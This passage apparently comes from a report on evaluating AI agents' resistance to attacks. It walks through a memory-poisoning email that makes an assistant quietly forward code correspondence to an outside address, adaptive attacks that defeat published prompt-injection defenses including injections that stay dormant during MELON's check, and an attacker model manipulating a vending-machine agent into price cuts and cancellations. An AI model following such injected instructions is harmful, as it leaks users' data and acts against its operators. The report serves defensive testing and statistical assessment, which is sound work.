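The exact counts are uncertain. Chu sorted all the papers alone and does not claim that any cell's count is accurate to better than one paper, so a cell with no defenses might really have one. Only 18 of the papers are mainly about defenses, and the search left out most company reports and talks at hacker conferences. The result is therefore only that the academic literature contains no defense for these cells; defenses may exist elsewhere.

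Chu found that none of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks on the two slowest time scales, so passing all of them provides no evidence about instructions that take effect in a later session. But researchers do study such attacks, and the number of papers on memory attacks that cross sessions rose from three to six in the last year of the survey. That increase is a reason not to read much into an empty or nearly empty cell, which may fill up once people start looking.

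Truong-Le and colleagues extracted 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources published by July 2026 and sorted them into eight classes, so a tester who ran one attack per class would try fewer than 3% of them. They also recorded 660 cases in which a source links a safeguard to an attack. Researchers had directly assessed the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of these cases (42%), and strong protection was uncommon even there. In the other 382, someone had proposed a defense for the attack but had not reported testing it. A table that only marks each class as having a defense would not show which defenses had been tested.

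### One email in nine schemes

An attack from Microsoft's first white paper shows how much the dividing principle matters. Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant with a long-term memory, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and attacked it as follows:

1. The assistant receives an email that appears to come from a colleague, Alice Smith. It asks an ordinary question about some technical documentation. It also asks the recipient to remember, for all future emails about the company's code, to "quietly forward" the response to an outside address.
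2. The assistant decides by itself to store this as a fact worth remembering.
3. Later, someone sends a harmless question about the code. The assistant looks in its memory, finds the instruction, answers the question and forwards the correspondence to the attacker.

The attack worked on four of ten later emails. It failed on the others because the assistant did not check its memory before replying. When the researchers changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to search its memory before answering any email, the success rate rose to over 80%. Ten emails are too few for a precise estimate, but the increase is large. A developer might make the same change just to get better answers, without thinking of it as a security setting.

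The table applies each scheme's published definitions to this attack. One scheme comes from a 2026 review of agents' attack surface by Ali Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun. That review is also titled *SoK* but is separate from the review of prompt security described earlier.

| Scheme and latest revision | Divides attacks by | Size | Where the email belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, version 2, June 2026 | Type of failure | 27 failure modes, plus seven | Memory poisoning, delivered by cross-domain prompt injection |
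| OWASP list for language-model applications, third version, August 2026 | Importance | 10 | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, or vector and embedding weaknesses |
| OWASP list for agents, first version, December 2025 | Importance | 10 | Memory and context poisoning, or agent goal hijack |
| ATLAS, monthly updates | Attacker's tactic and technique | 84 techniques in November 2025 | Three techniques in sequence: prompt injection, memory poisoning, and theft of data through a tool |
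| NIST, 2025 edition | Attacker's goal | 4 goals | Privacy, and arguably integrity |
| Cisco, version 2 | Objective, with outside direction kept apart from self-caused failure | Objectives divided into techniques | Goal hijacking |
| Chu | Layer and time scale | 28 cells | Memory layer, across sessions |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Decisive causal mechanism | 8 | Memory and retrieval poisoning |
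| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Goal, entry point and path | 7 goals, 8 entry points, 5 paths | State and memory, for stealing data and for persistence |

Truong-Le and colleagues give the firmest answer because they wrote rules for breaking ties. They place an attack in the memory class only if it requires poisoning the memory, not if memory is merely how the instruction arrives. Here the forwarding happens only because the assistant stored the instruction, so the attack belongs in the memory class. OWASP's list for language-model applications leaves three reasonable choices, since the email contains an injection, the result is a leak, and the memory relies on the kind of text search covered by the embeddings category.

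The choice of scheme affects how someone tests. A tester using Cisco's top-level category or NIST's goals could send one malicious email, see that the assistant forwards nothing, and count the class as covered. A tester using Chu's grid would have to wait for a second session, because the cell specifies one. The invented company with four classes of email attack would file Alice's message under visible plain text, which it had already tested 50 times without a failure.

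### When a list stays the same

OWASP's list for language-model applications hardly changed in its August edition (OWASP, 2026), which kept all ten categories, reordered eight and renamed one, according to Real Python. Over much the same period, Microsoft added seven categories, Cisco added an objective and ATLAS gained dozens of techniques, so the stability of OWASP's list is weak evidence that the main risks are now known.

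Part of the stability comes from the format. A top ten always has ten categories, so a new problem has to replace an old one, fit under a broader name, or go elsewhere. System prompt leakage became "hidden context exposure", which also covers developer instructions and tool descriptions, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Many agent-specific problems went into the separate list of December 2025.

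The order of the list also depends on judgment. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP compared its experts' votes for the 2026 edition with records of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to sort. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in the vote for the third time but would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

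That explanation is plausible, and Microsoft's red-team results support it, since injection was its testers' most reliable way to break in. Incident reports may also record a leak but not the injected text that caused it. But OWASP could give the same explanation for any feared attack that rarely appears in the records, so the low count should at least slightly reduce confidence in the ranking. The low count also shows that a list based only on incidents could omit an attack that skilled testers use routinely.

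Agreement between lists would be better evidence if different people had compiled them independently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues thank the OWASP agent list's review board, which included Peter Bryan and Dan Jones, leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team, and Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy. Version 1 of Microsoft's taxonomy cites OWASP's earlier work on threats to agents. This exchange probably improves each list, because reviewers can point out what a colleague forgot. But it also means that when several lists name the same classes, a buyer should not count each list as a separate confirmation, and an attack that these experts have not thought of is likely to be missing from all of them.

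## Experiments comparing fixed attack sets with adaptive attackers

In the hypothetical email assistant example, the company ran each of its 200 attacks once. A real attacker whose email fails can rewrite it and try again. Several research groups have measured how much difference this makes by taking defenses that block nearly all of a fixed attack set and letting people or programs revise the attacks. Most of the defenses fail, usually to prompt injection, which every major taxonomy of attacks on agents already covers.

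### How the comparison works

In the basic design, researchers keep the defense and the tasks the same and change only the attacker. They first run a fixed set of attacks. Then they run an adaptive attacker, who writes candidate attacks, tries them on the defended agent, scores how close each one came to succeeding, revises the best, and tries again.

The adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts, sees how the agent responded, and may know how the defense works. A large gap between the fixed and adaptive results doesn't show which of these advantages mattered, although a few experiments separate their effects.

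Some tests fall between the two designs. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers first optimized attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.0, then replayed the same attacks against each defense. The attacks were tailored to the model but not to the defenses, and the researchers call this test non-adaptive. A vendor that reports testing against "optimized attacks" may have run only this kind of test.

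Many of the experiments use AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces and bank accounts. Its four task suites are Slack, Banking, Workspace and Travel. Each attack test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, such as forwarding a report to an outside address, and puts the attacker's text in a tool's output. Automatic checks record whether the agent completed each task. AgentDojo comes with fixed attack templates, but researchers can substitute their own attacks and keep the tasks and checks.

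### Twelve defenses and four ways to attack them

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They used four methods, choosing for each defense the ones they expected to work best:

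- A gradient method uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the wording. The researchers consider such methods unreliable and used this one on a single defense.
- A reinforcement learning method trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. The attacker gets five tries per session and 32 sessions for each test case.
- A search method has one language model rewrite the most promising earlier attacks while another scores the results from 1 to 10. It can query the defended agent up to 800 times per test case.
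- In an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, over 500 people wrote attacks by hand and watched the agent respond.

Three of the defenses only change the prompt. RPO adds wording optimized to block jailbreaks, and the reinforcement learning attacker beat it 98% of the time. The other two target prompt injection. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while their search method succeeded more than 95% of the time.

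The detailed results show that the prompts contributed little to that 1%. It comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. With no extra defense, MetaSecAlign let through only 5% of the fixed attacks. The table gives results for two ordinary models. The fixed attack is a single AgentDojo template, and the last column is the share of user tasks that the agent completed.

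| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
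| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defense, so a vendor could have truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0% for any of these products, or for one that did nothing. The search results are more informative. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search method's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to about 50%. These differences are rough because results vary considerably between searches, but a defense that attackers can bypass may still stop some attacks.

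Three of the 12 defenses train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search method succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded in every test against StruQ, another defense against injection, and against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. Many of the successful attacks imitated messages from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalize, as researchers had already found with image classifiers.

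Four defenses put a separate detector in front of or behind the model to block suspicious text. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro it cut the share of user tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Many injections that got past the detectors looked like routine workplace instructions. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary business email.

The remaining two defenses rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The reinforcement learning attacker bypassed it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to the retrieved text.

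People did even better than the programs. At least one competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search method succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people because many of them worked on each scenario and the search method ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search method. A vendor who tests only with an automated attacker could therefore miss attacks that a skilled person would find.

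### Attempts, feedback and knowledge of the defense

An attacker might succeed eventually just by trying often enough, so *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested whether learning from failures adds anything. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked itself and the other two in 21 scenarios, about half of which involve indirect injection. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier responses, while the defender kept no memory between rounds.

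In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 and succeeded 1% of the time against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0% in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The first round resembles a fixed attack set because the attacker's opening doesn't respond to the defender, although the attacker writes a new opening each time.

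To isolate the effect of feedback, the researchers gave two attackers 15 attempts each in three scenarios and hid the earlier exchanges from one of them. The attacker with feedback succeeded in 13 of 36 contests and the other in none. A tester who made only 15 independent attempts could have reported that every attack failed. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper about training a model to attack other models, also found that revising an attack works better than making the same number of independent attempts, and that the advantage tends to grow with more attempts.

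Knowing how the defense worked made a smaller difference in the one case that Nasr and colleagues measured. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search method beat MELON 76% of the time without this knowledge. Once the attacker had the paper and the code, it soon found injections that stay inactive during MELON's second run, and its success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy about the design would have helped MELON a little, but too little for a certificate to rely on it.

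A defender can also learn. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier attempts, the attacker's successes fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17. An attacker may be able to prevent this learning by making each attempt in a new session. Evaluators should therefore report what each side remembers and how many attempts the attacker gets.

A tester who stops too early can miss a complete failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks of up to 500 rounds by an adaptive attacker who addresses the model directly. The strongest defenses that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, so they would have passed a 200-round test.

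One defense in that study, a filter on the model's output, withstood the adaptive attackers and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But it only had to stop the model from disclosing information, which is probably easier to check than whether an agent should send a particular email. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of the attacks in the study could not have worked against those defenses.

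### How much of the gap comes from adapting

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already bypassed eight defenses with success rates consistently above 50%. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the most successful fixed attack against each defense had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

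These figures aren't directly comparable. The fixed attacks ran on 420 test cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40. They chose cases in which the undefended model was vulnerable, which could have raised the adaptive figure even if adapting made no difference.

A fairer check is to compare each defense with the undefended model on the same cases. The table shows this comparison for Qwen3-4B, using success rates averaged over several attacks.

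| Defense | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |

PIGuard stopped about 90% of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it didn't reduce the overall success rate of adaptive attacks. The choice of cases can't easily explain this difference, because the undefended model faced the same cases as PIGuard in both the fixed and adaptive tests. MetaSecAlign lost less of its effectiveness against adaptive attacks and still cut the number that succeeded by more than half. However, earlier attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time against a larger model with the same training, so even results from adaptive tests depend heavily on the attacker.

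### Failures inside a class that was already on the list

The developers of these defenses built them to stop prompt injection or jailbreaks, tested them against those attacks and reported good results. A perfect list of attack classes would have led to the same tests and the same false confidence. A certificate rests on two premises, first that the taxonomy names every class, and second that the tests in each class represent every attack in it. The defenses failed because the second premise was false, even if the first was true.

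Testers could try to solve this by dividing prompt injection into narrower classes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted attacks from a large public competition into 27 strategies, such as imitating the model's own reasoning or promising it a reward. A test set that included all 27 would surely be better than one built on a single template. In training, too, He and colleagues found that variety helps. After they trained their model on fixed attacks alone, a search attack still succeeded in 50% of cases. When they trained it on attacks from a program rewarded for finding new strategies, the search attack succeeded in 17.5%.

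Narrower classes don't remove the problem. Dziemian and colleagues identified the 27 strategies after people had used them, and the most successful ones differed between agents that call tools, write code and operate a screen. Some attacks also depend on a particular defense. Nobody could have listed "injections that stay inactive during MELON's second run" before MELON existed. A taxonomy can include a class for attacks tailored to the defense, but a tester then has to study the defense to write those attacks.

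Even a large set of attacks that worked on one model can give a misleading measure of another model's security. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition against other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5 0% of the time. Attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is harder to break, worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. Two vendors could each truthfully say they had tested Opus against proven indirect injections and report very different results, depending on which attacks they used.

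Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on other models. A fixed set of past attacks is therefore useful for checking whether an old weakness has returned, but much less useful for evaluating a new model.

### Objections to the experiments

The most serious objection is that Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers too much help. Their search method received a detector's confidence score, while someone who emails a stranger's assistant may never even see what the assistant did. The researchers reply that they wanted to know whether the defenses work at all, not how much effort it takes to break them, and that a few days of computing time is no real barrier.

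Their attacks often needed far fewer than the 800 queries allowed. When the search method succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. A limit of ten emails per sender would have stopped more than half of these searches if the attacker could not practice elsewhere.

However, attackers can often practice elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red, their attacking model, a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After trying many messages there, GPT-Red attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The operator of the real machine would have seen few of the failed attempts. Limiting messages protects a product less when attackers can buy or build a close copy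 of it.

The search method succeeded 90% of the time when Model Armor, a commercial Google product, protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. This weakens the reasonable objection that a company's own product may be better than the defenses tested, some of which were research prototypes. The objection applies more strongly to He and colleagues' results, because they used models much smaller than those in leading commercial agents.

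The models in these experiments are also old by now, and newer ones resist injection considerably better, which is the best reason not to apply the 90% figures to current products. But the newer models still do worse when the attacker adapts, so fixed attack sets overstate how well they resist attacks.

### What newer models withstand

Dziemian and colleagues ran their competition in late 2025 with Gray Swan, a company that organizes public attacks on AI systems. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

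Opus 4.5 had the best result, but attackers still beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers showed no sign of running out of working attacks. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

These rates don't predict how often attackers will succeed in real life. The competitors could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would rarely know. But each attack had only one turn to work, and many attempts came from people with little experience.

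Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, and it resisted all of them. When GPT-Red attacked it in the same scenarios and could revise its attacks, a little under 4% succeeded. Earlier models did far worse, but a test using only the replayed attacks would have missed GPT-5.6's remaining vulnerability.

The 4% could be too low, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and a different attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. The figure could also be too high, because the test left out the protections that OpenAI puts around the model. In separate tests with strong attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s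 GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also notes that attacks arriving through tools succeeded more often than those typed directly into the chat.

Attack success rates for a single model can differ greatly between products, so a certificate that named only the model would be almost meaningless. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successes in 200 attempts against a coding agent. Against an agent that operates a computer screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

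Citing a later system card, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the older Opus 4.6 was 0%, but a stronger attacker, rather than a weaker model, could explain the increase. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection.

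The pattern is similar for jailbreaks. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts against both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with fixed disguises such as codes and role-play, and at most 0.2% worked. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

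Gray Swan now repeats its competition to keep the attacks current. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week public contest, with large prizes, in which people attack models inside the software that companies use to run their agents. This should make the tests more relevant to buyers, because the earlier competition tested models in simulated settings.

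## Estimating undiscovered attacks from test results

An assessor could apply two statistical methods to red-team results to estimate what the tests missed, although a fixed attack set is a poor sample of what an adaptive attacker will try. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate when every attempt has failed. Ecologists' methods for estimating unseen species use the rarest classes in a sample to estimate how many classes are missing. Both calculations are easy, but test results on agents rarely satisfy their assumptions.

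### A run of tests with no successes

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ attacks in a row all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failures and no successes, the upper bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of 300-attempt test runs would end without a success.

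A bound of 1% is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is at most 5%, an assessor needs a bound of about 0.05% per attempt, which takes roughly 5,800 failed attacks in a row. For any number of attempts, the assessor needs about 58 failed test attacks per attempt the attacker gets.

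For the hypothetical email assistant that blocked all 200 attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.5% overall but about 6% for each class of 50. The 1.5% bound applies to an attacker who uses the four classes equally often. For an attacker who always uses the weakest class, a success rate of up to about 6% would still be consistent with the test results.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose 300 attacks consist of 30 templates with ten rewordings each, and the rewordings of a template always succeed or fail together. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%.

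The bound also doesn't apply to an attacker who works differently from the tester. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers without feedback never succeeded, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on their success rate at about 8%. Attackers with feedback succeeded far more often than that.

### Estimating the classes nobody has found

An ecologist who nets insects in a forest for a week will miss some species. The rare species in the net help in estimating how many. If many species turned up only once, there are probably others that did not turn up at all. The common species are little help, because almost any week's catch would have included them.

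Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula, which Turing first developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Let $n$ be the number of finds and $f_1$ the number of classes that appear exactly once among them. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next find belongs to a new class is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

We can see why by removing each find from the sample in turn and checking whether the remaining finds include its class. A class that appeared only once will be missing, so $f_1$ of the $n$ finds would have belonged to a new class.

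The argument doesn't depend on how common each class is. If class $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance that none of the first $n$ finds belongs to it and the next one does is $p_i(1-p_i)^n$. Adding this up over all classes gives the chance that the next find is new. The expected number of classes seen exactly once in $n+1$ finds is $(n+1)\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$, so dividing it by $n+1$ gives the same sum.

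The Chao1 formula, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, estimates how many classes there are in total. It also uses $f_2$, the number of classes seen exactly twice. If the sample contains $S_n$ classes, then

$$\hat S = S_n + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The last term estimates $f_0$, the number of classes not seen at all. It comes from a standard inequality:

$$\Big(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}\Big)^2 \le \sum_i (1-p_i)^n \cdot \sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}.$$

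The left side is the square of the expected $f_1$, divided by $n^2$. On the right, the first sum is the expected $f_0$, and the second is twice the expected $f_2$, divided by $n(n-1)$. Solving for the expected $f_0$ gives the term in the formula as a lower bound.

Chao1 estimates a minimum number of classes, but there is no corresponding maximum. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) gives Chao's reason, which is that the chance of finding a new class never falls to zero and any number of classes could share it. A remaining 1.5% chance could come from one class or from a thousand very rare ones. An assessor can therefore use Chao1 to show that a list of classes is probably incomplete, but not that it is nearly complete.

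### An invented red-team run

Suppose a red team makes 200 successful attacks on an agent and sorts them into 12 classes. Three classes appear once, two appear twice, and the other seven account for the remaining 193 attacks. The chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new class is about $3/200$, or 1.5%. Chao1 gives

$$12 + \frac{199}{200}\cdot\frac{3^2}{2\cdot 2} \approx 14.2,$$

so there are probably at least 14 classes.

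A vendor could describe this result as 98.5% coverage, the share of further finds that should fall into known classes. It could also report 84%, because the team has found 12 of an estimated 14.2 classes, but even 84% may be too high.

Both estimates depend on a few rare finds. By a standard approximation, the 1.5% estimate has a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points. If one of the two classes seen twice had appeared a third time, Chao1 would have given more than 16 classes.

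The team can also use a related formula to predict that another 200 successful attacks would reveal one or two new classes. Ecologists usually don't predict further ahead than that, since their rule of thumb is to extrapolate only to twice the sample size.

### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on millions of randomly altered inputs to find ones that crash it. Each input counts as an individual animal, and its species is the path the program takes through its code on that input and whether it crashes.

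This definition lets a tester learn about the chance of a crash from a campaign that had none. The first crashing input would belong to a new species, so the chance of a crash on the next input can't exceed the chance of a new species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new species is therefore an approximate upper bound on the chance of a crash.

Böhme illustrates the method with a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images. The fuzzer found no crashes. The estimated totals in the first two rows come from applying Chao1 to Böhme's counts.

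| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | about 6,400 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |
| 1 week | 973 million | 5,392 | not stated | not stated | not stated | 5,408 |

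The estimate of the total was probably too high after 12 hours. After 24 hours it was certainly too low, because the fuzzer went on to find 5,392 paths. Chao1 gives a lower bound only on average, so a single estimate can be either too high or too low.

After 24 hours, the rule of three would give a much smaller upper bound on the chance of a crash, about 0.02 in a million. The species method is more conservative because it counts every new path as a possible crash. A conservative estimate is useful when the chance of finding an error changes during testing, as it does with most modern fuzzers.

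Böhme then ran ten 100-hour fuzzing runs on each of six widely used programs. For four of them, the average estimate of the total number of paths came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. For any one program, the ten estimates of the chance of finding a new path agreed to within a factor of about ten.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody knows the true number of paths. Böhme compared the early estimates with the estimate at 100 hours, which mainly shows that the method's estimates converge. When Böhme fuzzed one program, libxml2, for 800 hours, the fuzzer found an average of 10,846 paths. The figures at six and 48 hours had implied totals of only about 8,900 and 9,900.

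### Testing that changes as it learns

The formulas assume that each species keeps the same probability throughout. Böhme's fuzzer breaks this assumption because it saves and further modifies any input that reaches new code, which makes neighboring paths easier to find. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the number of paths seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000 just before the sixth hour, but then it rose steeply. A tester who stopped before the rise would have thought the work was nearly finished.

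Sudden increases can happen when one rare input opens up a whole region of a program. Some programs, for example, reject any file that doesn't start with a particular code. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. A red team testing an agent could see a similar increase if one trick gets past a filter that had blocked access to everything behind it.

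Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for fixed sampling substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer adapts its sampling to earlier results. An engineer who stopped testing once these estimates fell to the intended level of risk might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to actually reach it.

In 2023 Liyanage and colleagues examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. When they plotted coverage against time on a logarithmic scale, they could identify a plateau for only one program, though coverage often appears to level off on an ordinary graph. For most of the others, each tenfold increase in time kept adding about the same amount of new coverage. They also tested seven estimators of total coverage, including versions of Chao's, and all seven predicted maximums that the fuzzers later exceeded.

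In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Lee and colleagues partly corrected for learning. They divided a campaign into stretches short enough for the probabilities to change little, shuffled the results within each stretch, estimated its discovery rate, and projected the trend forward. On four of five programs, their predictions had at most a tenth of the older method's error.

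Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, addressed the problem of one input belonging to several species. If the first input covers 23 pieces of code, all 23 are singletons, meaning they have appeared once, and the Good-Turing formula gives a meaningless probability of 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. The same correction would suit attacks on agents, since a single email can be both prompt injection and memory poisoning.

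With fixed sampling, this method's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. With a fuzzer that learns, its estimates were typically about 30 times too high, compared with about 70 times for the estimator it improves on. A third estimator's results were at least 100 times too low on all eight programs. Overestimates waste testing time, but an estimate 100 times too low could lead an assessor to certify a system far too early.

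It is still unclear how much of the error comes from learning. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare fuzzers with and without feedback, and to use artificial programs in which the amount of reachable code is known. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler check for real programs. A tester can group the same results into 15-minute intervals and then 60-minute intervals, and should distrust the estimate of the total if it changes much. A red team could likewise group its finds by day and then by week.

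### From programs to language models

Researchers have used Good-Turing estimates on language models, but for questions other than security. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to reason about how often a model must state falsehoods. *Forking* (2026) uses Good-Turing to predict how often a familiar piece of text will continue in a way not found in the training data. Its estimate followed the pattern well but was too low overall.

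The closest figure for attacks is about 18%, the share of newly reported attacks that extended Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy. They measured it by classifying new reports, so it doesn't depend on the Good-Turing formula, but it reflects what researchers publish rather than what attackers do.

Böhme's method could also help when an agent withstands every attack and the red team has no successes to sort. An assessor could instead sort all the attempts by what the agent did, such as which tools it called and which filter stopped the attack. A theft would be a new class, so the share of attempts that were the only one in their class would give a rough upper bound on the chance that the next attempt ends in theft.

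This would be harder with an agent than with an image library because Böhme requires the same input to produce the same species every time, and a language model may respond differently to the same input. The assessor would have to treat the model's random choices as part of the input. The bound also covers only errors that the tester can detect. If a scorer records a leak as an ordinary web request, the leak is counted in a familiar class and doesn't affect the estimate.

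### Attackers choose what to try

A Good-Turing estimate applies to the next find by the same team working in the same way. Böhme says that all such estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. It may generate some inputs more often than others, provided those probabilities stay the same. If a red team writes only in English, the rate at which it finds new classes of attack could fall almost to zero, but this would not be evidence about attacks in other languages.

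An attacker who knows a technique from an unseen class can use it every time, so a 1.5% chance of a new class is less reassuring than it would be if attacks arrived at random.

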